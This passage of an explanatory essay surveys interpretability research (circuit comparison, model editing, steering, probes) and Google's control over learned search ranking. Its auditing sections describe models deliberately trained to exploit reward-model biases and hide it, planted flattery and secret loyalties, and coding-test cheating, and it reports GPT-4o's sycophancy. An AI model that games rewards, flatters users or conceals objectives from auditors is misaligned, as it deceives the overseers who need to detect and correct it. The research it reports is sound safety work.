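Sun and Toneva respond to the problem of multiple explanations by asking whether two models work in the same way, without first deciding how either works. Their method creates variants of a model by changing parts that don't affect the behaviour in question, so the variants should share the model's explanation. It then compares the internal activations. The score is 0 if a model always resembles its own variants more closely than it resembles the other model, and 1 if it resembles both equally.

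Sun and Toneva tested this on networks whose methods they knew. The task was to check whether a list of ten numbers contained each number from 1 to 10 exactly once. They wrote six solutions by hand, four that sort the list and two that count duplicates, and made 100 networks from each. All 600 networks were at least 96% accurate, so their outputs hardly distinguish them. Pairs of networks built from the same solution scored high, pairs that used different sorting methods averaged 0.43, and pairs that matched a sorting network with a counting network averaged 0.01.

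On the task with John and Mary, earlier researchers found one circuit in GPT-2 models and a different one in Pythia models. The new scores mostly fit that finding, averaging 0.13 between the families and 0.73 and 0.92 within them. If that holds up, a researcher could study the Pythia model with 160 million weights and apply the explanation to one 17 times its size. But two of the Pythia models were unexpectedly close to GPT-2 models, and Sun and Toneva don't know why. The method also depends on knowing which parts don't matter, so a mistake in the original circuit could carry over into the comparison.

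Hu and colleagues want researchers to state the rules they use to get from a measurement to a claim about a mechanism. They ask researchers to treat the choice of neurons, features or circuits as a hypothesis, and to separate information that is present in a network from information the network uses. They also distinguish showing that a part matters from showing what it does, which is probably their most useful distinction for judging a trace. An ablation that ruins an answer is consistent with many accounts of the part's job, so researchers should say beforehand what operation they think it performs, and what should change and what should stay the same when they disturb it. Hu and colleagues also suggest looking for results that hold across different methods. For example, separately trained dictionaries may differ in their individual features, while the broader groups of directions those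 features occupy stay much the same.

These rules are sensible and draw on decades of similar problems in neuroscience, but Hu and colleagues haven't tested whether following them reduces mistakes.

### What a well-supported trace looks like

The Dallas trace passes the test of stating a part's job in advance, because simply damaging the model would be unlikely to produce "Sacramento". There is weaker evidence for how much the answer depends on the two-step route, since the shortcut from "Dallas" to "Austin" could act as a backup and hide part of that route's contribution. To support a claim about how the model finds capitals in general, researchers would have to settle on the explanation first and then test it on many new prompts with different wording. They would also need to show that a different dictionary leads to the same two steps, and that randomly chosen features of similar strength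 don't have the same effect.

OpenAI's bracket-counting circuit has stronger support in one respect, because Gao and colleagues used it to predict a mistake on long nested lists before they had seen the model make it. A rival explanation that fitted the ordinary examples equally well would not necessarily have predicted that mistake.

Proof is the highest standard, but it is possible only when the network or the claim is small. The three formulas for the ranking network cover every possible page, and Hadad and colleagues' circuits cover every image within a stated distance of the starting images. For language models, a trace is well supported if it comes with a stated range of prompts and keeps making correct predictions about new ones, including predictions that competing traces get wrong.

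## Does looking inside let engineers predict and change what a model does?

*Does Localization Inform Editing?* (Hase, Bansal and colleagues, 2023) found almost no connection between where a model seemed to store a fact and where editing the model successfully changed that fact. Locating a fact in this way therefore gave little help in choosing where to edit.

The researchers used 652 facts that GPT-J, an open model with 6 billion weights, could complete correctly. To locate each fact, they used causal tracing, a form of activation patching. In one example, the model gives "Seattle" a probability of 0.923 after "The Space Needle is in the city of". Adding random noise to the numbers that represent "Space Needle" cuts this to 0.001. The researchers then copy activations from the original run into the noisy one, a few layers at a time. If restoring some layers raised the probability to 0.5,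 that would recover 54% of the loss and suggest that those layers carry much of the information.

In their main experiment, they made the edits with ROME, a method that changes one table of weights in a chosen layer so that the model gives a new answer, such as that the Autonomous University of Madrid is in Sweden. At layer 6, the usual choice, the edits achieved on average 99% of the possible increase in the new answer's probability. The average was above 96% at every other layer they tried except the last, although tracing often pointed to a different layer. The choice of layer explained 94.7% of the variation in success, and adding the tracing results raised this to 94.8%.

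When nearly every edit succeeds, success varies too little for location to explain much. But location also explained little under stricter measures, such as whether the edit carried over to paraphrases and left similar facts unchanged. The same was true for other editing methods, and tracing helped only slightly when the goal was to erase or strengthen a fact.

Hase and colleagues suggest that an edit in one layer can override what other layers contribute, because each layer adds to the residual stream. For example, if five layers each add 2 points to the score for "Seattle", an edit to any one of them that adds 15 points for "Portland" outweighs their total of 10. This is a hypothesis, and the experiments covered only short English prompts and models no larger than GPT-J.

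Causal tracing also locates the same fact in different layers depending on the wording. *KnowledgeDebugger* (2026) reports that causal tracing placed the Eiffel Tower's location at layer 16 for "is in the middle of", layer 12 for "You can find the Eiffel Tower in the city of", and layer 20 for a third wording. An engineer using these results to pick one layer to edit would pick a different layer for each wording.

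Engineers also can't safely infer from a successful edit where a model handles a behavior. In *Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?*, Wang and Veitch (2025) studied truthfulness in a model with 1,024 attention heads. They picked the 16 heads whose activations best separated true answers from false ones. A simple edit worked much better on those heads than on random ones, which would usually be good evidence that they handle truthfulness. But when the researchers used training to find the best possible edit for each set of heads, the random heads often did just as well. Five of 24 randomly chosen heads did as well even when edited alone.

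Their edits could force the behaviour from many places because they had been trained to produce it. Replacing the "Texas" features with "California" features in Claude 3.5 Haiku is less open to this objection, because the researchers took the California features from another prompt and did not train an edit to produce "Sacramento".

### Overwriting a fact and erasing it

Changing a model's answer may leave the old fact inside it, and that fact can reappear when someone rephrases the question. Where engineers edit the model seems to matter more for removing the fact altogether than for changing the answer.

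Guo, Syed and colleagues (2024), in *Mechanistic Unlearning*, argue that tracing effects on the output tends to find the parts of a model that turn stored information into an answer, and miss the parts that look the information up. They therefore searched for the lookup step directly. Using facts about which sport an athlete plays, they trained simple classifiers to predict the sport from each layer's activations, and chose the layers where the classifiers' accuracy rose quickly.

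Edits confined to those layers held up better when the researchers switched to multiple-choice questions, and when they retrained the model on half of the original facts and checked whether the other half came back. Edits guided by output tracing often did no better than updating the whole model. This confirms the doubts of Hase and colleagues about output tracing, but suggests that understanding the mechanism better can help engineers edit a model.

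Nobody knows where an ordinary model stores a fact, so Boglioni, Rousset and colleagues (2026), in *LACUNA*, built models in which the location was known. They randomly picked 1,200 fictional people from an existing collection of invented personal details, such as phone numbers and driver's licences, and split them into six groups. They assigned each group its own random 5% of the eligible weights and let the texts about that group change only those weights. Then they used existing "unlearning" methods to try to remove the information about three groups while keeping the information about the other three.

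The methods stopped the models from giving out the details, but they were highly imprecise in choosing which weights to change, and attacks could bring the details back. When the researchers supplied the correct locations, even a simple method erased the details well and resisted the attacks. Knowing the exact locations would therefore be valuable, at least when a fact is confined to one location. Ordinary training doesn't confine facts like this, so the same method might need to change far more weights in a commercial model and do more damage.

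Editing methods have improved since ROME. *Understanding AI from the Inside* reports that early methods substantially harmed models' general abilities, and that newer ones such as AlphaEdit and CrispEdit have largely reduced this harm. The review also warns that a precise editor can insert a falsehood as easily as it can correct one.

### Steering a model with a chosen direction

Engineers can also leave the weights alone and change the activations while the model runs. In activation steering, they add a chosen list of numbers, called a steering vector, to the activations at one or more layers:

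new activation = old activation + strength × direction

*Understanding AI from the Inside* gives the example of a medical chatbot that tells a patient who has fainted to go to hospital, then gives in when the patient insists it was only stress. To counter this, engineers collect examples of standing firm and of giving in, then subtract the average activations for giving in from those for standing firm. With only two activations, averages of (3, 1) for standing firm and (1, 2) for giving in would produce the direction (2, −1). Adding this direction at a strength of 0.5 would change activations of (1, 3) to (2, 2.5).

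Steering needs no retraining, and engineers can adjust its strength continuously. But they could also simply tell the chatbot in its prompt not to abandon sound medical advice under pressure. Steering is worth the effort only if it works better than that instruction or provides something a prompt can't.

*AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) made the comparison with sets of 500 concepts on two Gemma 2 models. A language model gave each answer three scores from 0 to 2, for how well it expressed the concept, how well it responded to the user's instruction and how fluent it was. The overall score was the harmonic mean of the three. Scores of 2, 2 and 1 give 1.5, but a single 0 makes the overall score 0. An answer that mentions the Golden Gate Bridge in every sentence and ignores the question therefore scores 0.

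Prompting came first and fine-tuning second. Steering with features from sparse autoencoders was not competitive, and even the simple difference between averages did better.

Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, argue that this result was unfair to sparse autoencoders because many features had poor labels. They matched features to tags that people had put on Stack Exchange posts, such as "baseball", and chose a separate steering strength for each feature. The features then did almost as well as LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that takes less compute, though still not as well as prompting. The pipeline kept only the 50 best matches left after filtering, so an engineer may find no such match for a particular concept.

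*Does Steering Break Your Model?* (Yang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) is the most thorough recent comparison. It tests 23 methods and also measures damage to knowledge, mathematics, safety and other abilities. The table shows some of its results for the smaller of two Gemma 2 models, with all scores on scales from 0 to 2.

| Method | Gain in expressing the concept | Loss of relevance, English prompts | Loss of relevance, other languages |
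|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt written by a language model | 0.96 | 0.11 | 0.20 |
| LoRA | 1.08 | 0.30 | 0.47 |
| Full fine-tuning | 1.17 | 0.68 | 0.69 |
| A-PSR steering | 1.31 | 0.48 | 0.58 |
| Difference between averages | 0.31 | 0.27 | 0.61 |

A-PSR learns its directions by training and varies their strength from token to token. Its answers expressed the concepts most clearly but strayed further from the question than prompted answers did. The figures for full fine-tuning cover only 13 concepts, compared with 50 for the other methods. When Yang and colleagues combined the side effects into one score, no steering method on either model had a stronger effect than prompting without also having worse side effects. They still see a use for steering when someone wants a very strong effect and accepts the side effects.

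A vector can work well on average and still be unreliable. *Activation Steering Induces Emergent Misalignment* (2026) cites earlier work in which a vector that worked on some inputs had a weaker effect, no effect or the opposite effect on others. A vector meant to make the chatbot stand firm might work in the engineer's tests but make the chatbot more compliant with some patients.

### Predicting the side effects

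In *Forecasting Side Effects of Activation Steering* (2026), Ong, Sim and colleagues steered three open models towards about 50 behaviours each and measured changes in 67 behaviours. Steering towards one behaviour changed roughly 22 to 33 others. The typical significant change was 0.20 to 0.25 points on a four-point scale, while steering in random directions changed scores by only about 0.007.

Ong and colleagues found that the angle between the directions for two behaviours doesn't predict how steering towards one will affect the other. Engineers often use this angle to check for side effects, expecting that steering towards a new behaviour won't affect refusals of harmful requests if the two directions are nearly at right angles. In one model, steering towards thoroughness made answers disclose more uncertainty, but steering towards disclosing uncertainty made them less thorough. The angle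 is the same whichever direction the engineer adds, so it can't predict these opposite effects.

Looking further into the model helped predict the effects of steering. Using ordinary text and no steering, Ong and colleagues learned how a change at the layer to be steered affects a later layer, and trained a classifier at that later layer to recognise each behaviour. They then used both to predict whether a steering vector would strengthen or weaken a behaviour. For the major side effects that the method flagged, the prediction was right in 68–78% of cases. With only two possible answers, that accuracy is useful for deciding what to test but too low to replace the test.

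### Searching a model for a concealed objective

In 2025, Anthropic tried a harder task in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*. Four teams had to work out what was wrong with a model without knowing anything about its training.

The model's concealed objective was to get high scores from reward models, which are trained to stand in for human raters during training. Its makers trained it on invented documents about some 50 biases that reward models supposedly have, such as giving higher scores to responses that recommend films or to recipes that include chocolate. Further training taught the model to exploit these biases and hide that it did. Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues (2025), in *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism*, describe the procedure and repeat most of it on an open model.

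Three of the four teams had the model's weights and training data, and all three found the objective. The fourth could only exchange text with the model and failed to find it. The successful teams used sparse autoencoders, tried to trick the model in conversation, and searched the training data.

The exercise can't separate the contribution of the internal tools from that of the data. Every team that had the weights also had the data, which included documents that described the biases outright. A team could find those documents without looking at any activations. The sparse autoencoder also had an advantage, because its makers had trained it on those same documents.

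The replication removed that advantage by using a ready-made sparse autoencoder. Black-box methods, which use only the model's text, failed to reveal the objective. But one of the autoencoder's features was active when the model recommended films, added pointless decimal places or urged people to vote, which suggests that these behaviors had a common cause. In the original model, the same feature was active on chemistry and other technical text, so its label would not have revealed the objective. The researchers also already knew the objective, and they did not test whether the feature would have helped an auditor who didn't.

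Exercises with human teams are hard to repeat. *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* points out that experts are scarce and that auditors can't repeat a game once they know the answer. In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) therefore used an AI agent running on Claude Haiku 4.5 as the auditor. They built 56 models with concealed behaviours, including flattery, a secret loyalty to Russia's interests and opposition to AI regulation. The agent investigated each model 16 times with each set of tools, and succeeded if one of its ten final guesses was right.

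The agent succeeded in 35.5% of runs with ordinary chat alone and in 58.0% with the best tool, which didn't use the suspect model's internals. In that tool, another language model wrote many different text openings, and the suspect model continued them outside the usual chat format.

The tools that read or changed activations helped mainly with models that had learned their behaviour from documents and had the weaker of two kinds of training against confessing. With those models, the tools raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9%. On the hardest models, which had learned from example conversations and had the stronger training, no tool added more than 2.1 percentage points. Steering models towards honesty made the results worse, because the models confessed to faults they didn't have, which led the agent to pursue false leads.

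Sparse autoencoders gave little benefit overall but helped a lot in one case, a model that opposed AI regulation. They revealed features related to regulation and criticism of government, which raised the agent's successes from one run in 16 to eight. Two of the text-based tools each reached 15. In another case, the autoencoders revealed features related to the input formats of programming competitions, a good clue that the model was cheating on coding tests, but the agent asked general questions about code and missed it.

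A more capable investigator might have followed up that clue, so these figures partly reflect the agent's ability. The planted behaviours may also be easier to find than ones that develop during ordinary training, because the narrow training used to plant them leaves unusually clear traces. Even so, after three years of work, sparse autoencoders were still not the best first tool for an auditor who could also question the model at length.

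### When a simple classifier is enough

Google DeepMind's interpretability team had reached a similar conclusion in March 2025, when it tested sparse autoencoders on the practical task of detecting harmful intent in users' requests. It compared them with a linear probe, which multiplies each activation by a learned weight, adds up the results and flags the request if the total is high enough. The probe was nearly perfect, even on kinds of requests missing from its training examples. Classifiers that used a small number of sparse autoencoder features did distinctly worse on those unfamiliar requests. The team then made sparse autoencoder research a lower priority.

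This fits the other half of Wu and colleagues' comparison, in which simple methods that read the activations were best at detecting a concept, although prompting was best at making a model express one.

A probe also needs very little computation. For one layer of Kimi K3, it would need 7,168 weights and a threshold, and about 14,000 operations per token, compared with the roughly 208 billion the model already performs. In January 2026, Google DeepMind researchers reported that probes were helping to catch misuse in versions of Gemini that the public uses. Getting them ready took more work than early tests suggested, because probes that did well on short prompts could fail on long ones.

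Sawant and Krejčí (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks*, compare probes to thermometers because probes can show that information is present in a layer, but not whether the model uses it. That would be a serious weakness if the probe were meant to explain the model's behavior, but a probe used as an alarm for harmful requests only has to be right often enough to be useful. Harmful requests are rare, so most alarms may still be false, but an operator can use them to choose which requests get a slower, more careful check.

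A probe needs examples of what it is supposed to detect, but a sparse autoencoder can help engineers notice a possible problem that nobody had thought to look for, as it did with the model that opposed regulation. This is probably a better reason to keep using sparse autoencoders than their record at steering or classification.

### What developers do when behaviour goes wrong

On 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, that made it flatter users and agree with them far too readily. The company first changed the model's standing instructions, a change that took effect quickly, and began restoring the previous version on 28 April.

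OpenAI traced the flattery to training signals rather than to neurons or features. The update had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and OpenAI concluded that the update's changes had together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting flattery. The explanation is plausible because people tend to like answers that agree with them, but it doesn't show what changed inside the model. OpenAI revised its training signals and said it would treat flattery as a possible reason to block a release.

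The rollback worked without anyone knowing which weights produced the flattery. OpenAI needed a copy of the old model and evidence that the new one was worse. Restoring the old version, which millions of people had already used, was less risky than steering the new one away from flattery, because a steering vector tends to change many other behaviours too.

OpenAI was slower to get the evidence. Its standard tests and a trial with a small group of users had given good results, but it had not tested specifically for flattery before release. Some expert testers had said the model felt slightly off, but the company released it because the other results were favourable.

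Developers can't always identify the cause of a model's behaviour, even at the level of training. In November 2026, OpenAI reported an unwanted change in GPT-6 Astra's behaviour that had grown during reinforcement learning, but the company had not found the exact cause.

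## What control did Google's engineers keep as search ranking became learned?

Google's search engineers kept machine learning largely out of ranking for about a decade. When they began using it in 2015, they tried to keep the ability to find and fix bad results. Outsiders know a good deal about this mainly because Google's engineers had to describe the system in court after the US government sued the company for monopolising search.

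### Singhal's reluctance and RankBrain

Amit Singhal ran Google Search until 2016. In Wired's *Artificial Intelligence Is Transforming Google Search* (2016), the former Google engineer Edmond Lau says Singhal had a "philosophical bias" against machine learning. Google's advertising team adopted neural networks while the search team held back. According to The Christian Science Monitor, Singhal worried that learned ranking might be unpredictable and that people could not see how it worked.

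Pandu Nayak, who joined Google in 2004 and later led its search quality team, described the same attitude under oath in October 2023. His testimony is in the US District Court for the District of Columbia's *Transcript of Bench Trial, Day 24 (Morning Session)* (2023). He said engineers wrote the ranking functions by hand because things "reliably" went wrong and they wanted to know which part of the system had failed. They let computers fit some of the numbers in those functions to data, but the functions stayed simple enough to understand.

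RankBrain, a neural network launched in 2015, was the first big departure. It uses the text of a query and a page to score how relevant the page is. It represents words as lists of numbers, with similar lists for words of similar meaning, so what it learns about one query carries over to another that uses a synonym. This helps with queries Google has never seen before, for which it has no past clicks to use. Claims Journal's *Google Turns Web Search Over to Artificial Intelligence Machines* reported that these made up about 15% of each day's queries.

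The best-known figures about RankBrain come from a test in which Google asked its search engineers to look at some pages and guess which one its search engine would rank first. The engineers were right 70% of the time and RankBrain 80%. The test only measured how well each could predict Google's own ranking, so a network that had copied all of that ranking's mistakes would have done very well. The Christian Science Monitor took the result to mean that RankBrain ranked pages better than people did, which the test didn't measure.

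Greg Corrado, a Google research scientist, said that in experiments, turning RankBrain off hurt users about as much as leaving out half the pages on Wikipedia would. Within a few months, RankBrain was the third most important of the hundreds of signals that Google combined to order its results.

Singhal approved the rollout, so he was evidently willing to accept some machine learning. In February 2016 he announced his retirement. Vanian (2016), in *Google's Search Guru To Step Down*, reported that John Giannandrea, Google's head of machine learning, would replace Singhal. The appointment came so soon after RankBrain that it prompted a public debate about whether engineers would still be able to explain and adjust the ranking.

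### Did the engineers understand RankBrain?

A month later Paul Haahr, a senior engineer who worked on ranking, took questions at SMX West, a search marketing conference. Search Engine Roundtable's *Google's Paul Haahr* (2016) reported that he said Google did not fully understand RankBrain. The reporter, who was in the room, thought Haahr was partly joking.

John Mueller of Google later rejected the claim that the company's engineers don't know exactly what makes up their algorithm. Search Engine Roundtable contrasted his denial with a report by the journalist Danny Sullivan, who wrote that Google engineers had told him they didn't really understand how RankBrain worked.

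Both accounts can be true. An engineer could know the algorithm's composition, meaning the signals that go into it and how they combine, and still not know why RankBrain ranked a particular page highly. The article's author guessed that no one person knew the whole algorithm, but that most engineers could work out why it had handled a query badly. Nayak's testimony suggests this guess was about right.

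### From trillions of pages to ten links

Google narrows the web down in stages, and neural networks do most of their work near the end.

| Stage | Pages left | How Google chooses them |
|---|---|---|
| Indexing | Hundreds of billions | Judgements about spam, quality and freshness |
| Retrieval | Tens of thousands | Matching words, plus some additions from RankEmbed |
| First scoring | Several hundred | Signals for topic, page quality, location and past clicks |
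| Detailed scoring | About ten shown | More signals, including RankBrain and DeepRank |

For each word, the index lists the pages that contain it, like the index at the back of a book. For the query "currency conversion", the computer goes down the lists for both words and keeps the pages that appear on both. The lists are too long to read to the end, so Google puts the pages most likely to be good near the top and stops when it has enough.

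RankEmbed is a learned system that finds pages this word matching can miss. It turns the query and every page into lists of numbers, then scores each page by multiplying its list by the query's, number by number, and adding the results. In an invented example with two numbers per list, a query at (0.8, 0.6) scores 0.96 with a page at (0.6, 0.8) and 0.28 with a page at (0.8, −0.6). RankEmbed would retrieve the first page even if it shared no words with the query.

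The first round of scoring then uses several signals, including Navboost, a record of which results people clicked for past queries, kept separately for different places and device types. Navboost covered 18 months of searches until 2017 and now covers 13. Google found that the shorter record made no meaningful difference to quality.

RankBrain came in much later and adjusted the scores of only the top 20 or 30 pages. A mistake could move the 25th page to the top, but not the 5,000th. Nayak said one reason for this limit was that RankBrain was too expensive to run on hundreds or thousands of pages. Some of the engineers' protection against a bad learned score was therefore a side effect of the cost of computing, and cheaper chips could remove it.

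### Why the networks only contribute to the score

The judge, Amit Mehta, asked Nayak how all these models fitted together. Nayak answered that Google added their outputs as extra signals to ranking functions that engineers understood, rather than turning the whole ranking over to the models. Other signals, such as page quality, could balance the models' outputs, so Google kept what he called "a modicum of control".

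He explained his reasons more fully that afternoon, according to the US District Court for the District of Columbia's *Transcript of Bench Trial* (2023). A government lawyer showed him a 2019 Google presentation that gave this reason for not turning ranking over entirely to deep learning: "Still a black box, various protections to limit model." He then gave a similar reason, saying that handing everything to a deep learning system would be risky for Google or anyone else because the result would be very hard to control.

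An invented example shows what engineers gain from keeping the learned score separate.

| | Page A | Page B |
|---|---|---|
| Topic | 5 | 4 |
| Page quality | 4 | 1 |
| Learned signal | 1 | 6 |
| Total | 10 | 11 |

Page B ranks first, and the engineers can see that this is because of the learned signal. If they halve that signal's weight, Page A wins by 9.5 to 8. They can do this without knowing why the network gave Page B a 6. But the change affects every other query too, including those where the network was right, so they have to test it on a large sample of queries before they release it.

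Google's engineers had good reasons to accept a signal they couldn't explain. RankBrain ignored word order, so it treated "dog bites man" and "man bites dog" as the same. DeepRank, which Google built from its 2018 language model BERT, takes word order into account. For the test query "can you get medicine for someone pharmacy", the old system's top result was about filling prescriptions in general, while DeepRank found a page about whether a friend or relative could pick one up. Nayak called DeepRank the largest improvement to search since RankBrain.

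He was confident that DeepRank had learned something about language and something about the world, but said he would be "hard-pressed" to be more precise. When the lawyer suggested that this part was the black box, he agreed.

Mueller later set a similar condition for using machine learning at all. As Search Engine Roundtable's *Not All Google Search Algorithms Are Suitable For Machine Learning* reports, he wrote that it had to improve results and also leave engineers room to remove bias, debug the system and make critical corrections.

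### What an engineer sees when a result looks wrong

The US Department of Justice's *January 31, 2025 Call with Google Engineer Pandu Nayak* (2025) contains notes of a call in which Nayak demonstrated Google's internal debugging screen. He searched for "james allan umass", after a professor who was on the call. The screen showed that the system had interpreted "umass" as the University of Massachusetts, "James" as a first name, and "Allan" as a possible misspelling of "Allen". It then listed the ten results, each with a score for each main signal and a total. Another view compared any two results signal by signal.

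This kind of trace is useful because people decided what each number would measure. Google has more than 100 raw signals, and it combines them into the main ones like this:

main signal = w₁ × log(raw signal 1) + w₂ × log(raw signal 2) + …

Suppose one raw signal is the number of links to a page, its weight is 2, and the logarithms are base 10. A page with 100 links gets 4 points from this signal, and a page with 1,000 gets 6. Multiplying the number of links by ten always adds 2 points, whatever the other signals are.

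According to the notes, Google also designs its signals so that raising one always pushes the ranking in the same direction. In the tiny ranking network at the start, by contrast, an extra matching word could raise or lower a page's score.

Hyung-Jin Kim spent years as an engineer on Navboost and started Google's page quality team. He said that almost all of Google's ranking signals were "hand-crafted", apart from RankBrain and DeepRank, according to the US Department of Justice's *February 18, 2025 Call with Google Engineer HJ Kim* (2025).

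Kim used "hand-crafted" loosely. Engineers look at the data, choose a curve (often an S-shaped one called a sigmoid) and work out the threshold at which it should turn from low to high. Sometimes they pick the midpoint themselves. For most signals they use regression, which fits the curve to clicks, page content and human ratings. Data therefore determine many of the numbers in a hand-crafted signal, as they do in a neural network, but each curve has only a few numbers, and an engineer chose its purpose.

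One of Google's basic signals is how long people stayed on a page before they went back to the results. An invented curve for it, with a threshold of 30 seconds, might be

signal = 1 / (1 + e^(−0.1 × (seconds − 30)))

| Time on the page | Threshold at 30 seconds | Threshold at 20 seconds |
|---|---|---|
| 10 seconds | 0.12 | 0.27 |
| 30 seconds | 0.50 | 0.73 |
| 50 seconds | 0.88 | 0.95 |

If engineers find that the signal is unfair to pages that answer a question quickly, they can lower the threshold to 20. They know in advance how this will change the signal for every page on the web, whereas nobody can predict the effect of changing one weight in DeepRank that precisely.

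Kim said engineers did this work by hand so that "if anything breaks Google knows what to fix". One example is content farms, companies that paid students 50 cents an article to write thousands of articles on each topic. Google had been judging a page's quality partly by how many other pages linked to it, and advertisers exploited this with large sites full of useless content. Engineers could see which signal was failing, and they built new signals for page quality.

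Kim thought Google had a big advantage over Microsoft here, because Microsoft's search engine, Bing, relied on complex learned functions that were hard to repair. This is weak evidence, since he was describing a competitor's system. Nayak testified that Google had usually beaten Bing by three or four points on Google's own 100-point quality scale, but this lead doesn't show that readable signals work better. Google also had a larger index and, according to the Justice Department, 16 times as much data as its nearest competitor.

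Engineers can also know what is wrong and still fail to keep it fixed. In 2017 Google found that Bing's results arrived about 300 milliseconds sooner than its own on mobile browsers. Google knew that its teams kept adding images and features that made pages slower. According to a slide shown at the trial, Google raised the problem every couple of years, but "we keep ending up back here again". Response time is easy to measure, but hardly any team wanted to give up its own improvements to protect it. Nayak said that giving each team a limit seemed to work better.

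### Splitting DeepRank's score into parts

A single DeepRank score gives an engineer little help in understanding why a page ranked well. Nayak said in the 2025 call that Google had found a way to break DeepRank's output into signals resembling its traditional ones. Combining these predicted signals with the traditional ones gave better results. Kim mentioned a system called eDeepRank that is meant to split signals from language models into components to make them more transparent, though he didn't know the details.

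Neither set of notes explains the method, but the result would help engineers correct bad scores. Suppose DeepRank gives an obviously rubbish page 7 points, 1 for topic and 6 for page quality. An engineer would know to check the quality part. They could compare it with the hand-crafted quality signal for the same page and reduce it if necessary, without changing the topic part.

But the 6 still comes from a network that nobody can read. A predicted signal that resembles page quality on most pages may differ from it on unusual ones, just as a neuron's label can fail on new examples. The split leaves Google with a smaller unexplained part, in a known place in the formula.

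### Why engineers didn't simply aim for clicks

A learned system also needs an objective. Google avoids simply predicting clicks, Nayak said in the 2025 call, because they are easy to manipulate and a poor guide to whether search is getting better for users. Clicks still have advantages, since they are free and abundant and come from people who know what they were looking for, which an outside judge can only guess.

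His testimony gave a more specific reason. Small improvements to page quality tended to worsen the results of Google's experiments with real users. He described page quality as "a little anticorrelated with clicks" and attributed this to clickbait. If Google moves a page with a sensational headline down, some people still look for it, which counts as a failure in the experiment. A system trained only to maximize clicks would put the page back at the top.

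Click data also favours pages that are already popular. Old pages have had longer to collect clicks, so Google has to compensate or its results go stale. An early signal divided the number of clicks on a link by the number of times Google had shown it, which favoured links that were already at the top.

Suppose the first result for "currency conversion" gets 30 clicks per 100 views and the second gets 20. If the top result typically gets 30 clicks, whatever the page, and the second typically gets 15, then the first page is only average for its position, while the second gets a third more clicks than expected. A ranking based on the raw numbers would still keep the first page on top, where it would go on collecting clicks. A Google engineer noticed the problem and wrote a version that accounted for position.

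Google bases its main measure of search quality on human ratings. About 16,000 raters around the world judge how well results match a sample of queries and whether they come from reliable sources. The raters follow a public 160-page document and have to pass a test on it. Google combines their ratings into a score from 0 to 100, called information satisfaction. Removing Wikipedia from the index would lower the score by about half a point.

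Nayak called the raters' guidelines Google's "product spec", and they are probably the most direct control people have over the learned parts of the ranking. An engineer with a new idea tests it on a set of, say, 15,000 queries whose results already have ratings. Raters only need to look at pages that the change brings in for the first time, so the tests are quick, and they work even when nobody can explain DeepRank's scores. One bar of a chart shown in court represented 616,386 of these tests.

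According to a 2019 Google presentation, raters have only a few minutes to grasp a topic that a user may have known for years. Nayak accepted that a system could score well with raters and still disappoint users. But he described experiments in which Google changed the quality of its results and measured how much people searched. People searched more when the raters' score was higher, even though they hadn't been told about the change. Google's analysts warned that this might not hold for much larger changes.

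Google trained RankBrain, DeepRank and RankEmbed on clicks as well as ratings, and Nayak agreed that RankBrain could not learn from ratings alone. Raters decide whether a change counts as an improvement, but much of what the networks learned came from clicks, which Google's engineers distrust.

### How far to trust an account made for a lawsuit

The notes of the two calls come from the second stage of the case, when the court was deciding what Google had to do about its monopoly. Google opposed giving competitors its data. Apart from the outside expert, James Allan, everyone listed on the calls was from Google, its law firm or a consulting firm.

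Google had an interest in making its signals sound simple. Kim argued that competitors with Google's click and query data could easily work out its curves and thresholds, which is more convincing if the signals are simple curves drawn by people. The notes are also redacted summaries, and neither man was under oath.

The trial testimony is stronger because Nayak was under oath and a government lawyer cross-examined him. But Google had something to gain there too, since it wanted to show that its search engine was better because of good engineering more than its huge supply of user data. The government had its own explanation for Google's caution about AI. Alba and Nylen (2023) reported in *Google and the government agree that it hid its AI dominance* that the Justice Department claimed Google had held back new AI tools for fear of losing its monopoly. That might explain why Google was slow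 to release a chatbot, but it doesn't explain very well why Singhal's team avoided machine learning in ranking long before chatbots were a threat.

The most persuasive evidence is older than the lawsuit, which began in 2020. The reports of Singhal's reluctance date from 2016, and the slide about limiting the "black box" from 2019. Together with the testimony, they make it very likely that Google deliberately kept its ranking easy to trace. Kim's claim that Google knows what to fix if anything breaks has much less support. It may well be true of the hand-crafted signals, but Google hasn't published how often its engineers find the cause of a bad result, or how long it takes them.

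Only Google can inspect its readable system. In September 2025 Mehta ordered the company to share some data with competitors, including data connected with RankEmbed, as PPC Land's *Google's RankEmbed system forced to share secrets in antitrust remedy* reported. Google appealed. Elizabeth Reid, its head of Search, argued in a sworn statement that fighting spam depends on obscurity. If spammers saw Google's spam scores, she said, they could look for sites that Google trusts and hack those. She has a point, but because of this secrecy, someone whose website drops from first place to fiftieth can't see the table of scores that would help explain why.

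### How far language models had taken over by late 2026

In 2021, The National's *Google's AI researchers propose a new kind of search engine* described a more radical design, in which a single model would respond to the query without separate retrieval and ranking steps. By January 2025, Nayak was saying that Google was rethinking its search system "from the ground-up", with language models in a more prominent role. One obstacle was how long the models take to run.

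A year later, many of the old parts were still there. Search Engine Roundtable's *Google Search Monopoly Appeal Legal Docs Mention Search Signals* (2026) quotes Reid's statement, which describes an index built with signals for page quality, freshness and spam. The statement also covers RankEmbed and Glue, a version of Navboost for the other features on the results page, which still used 13 months of search records. X, by contrast, lets a single model rank its social media feed. But Reid was describing the data Google had to share, and her statement doesn't show how much each part affects the final order. Language models could have become much more influential while all the older signals remained.

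Learned models can also influence search without running on live queries. MUM, a large language model that Google announced in 2021, was too big and slow to run each time someone searched. Google used it to train smaller models, and in one year it contributed to about 90 changes to search. One of these smaller models recognises when a person searching may be suicidal, so that Google can show a helpline. Engineers who examined only the live models would miss the source of much of this model's behaviour.

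The bigger change by 2026 was the AI-written answers Google shows above the links. Wired's *Even If You Hate AI, You Will Use Google AI Search*, from May 2026, describes them as convenient enough to draw in people who dislike AI. The article contrasts them with a meeting its writer attended 17 years earlier, where about three dozen engineers, managers and executives reviewed searches that had produced poor results and suggested fixes.

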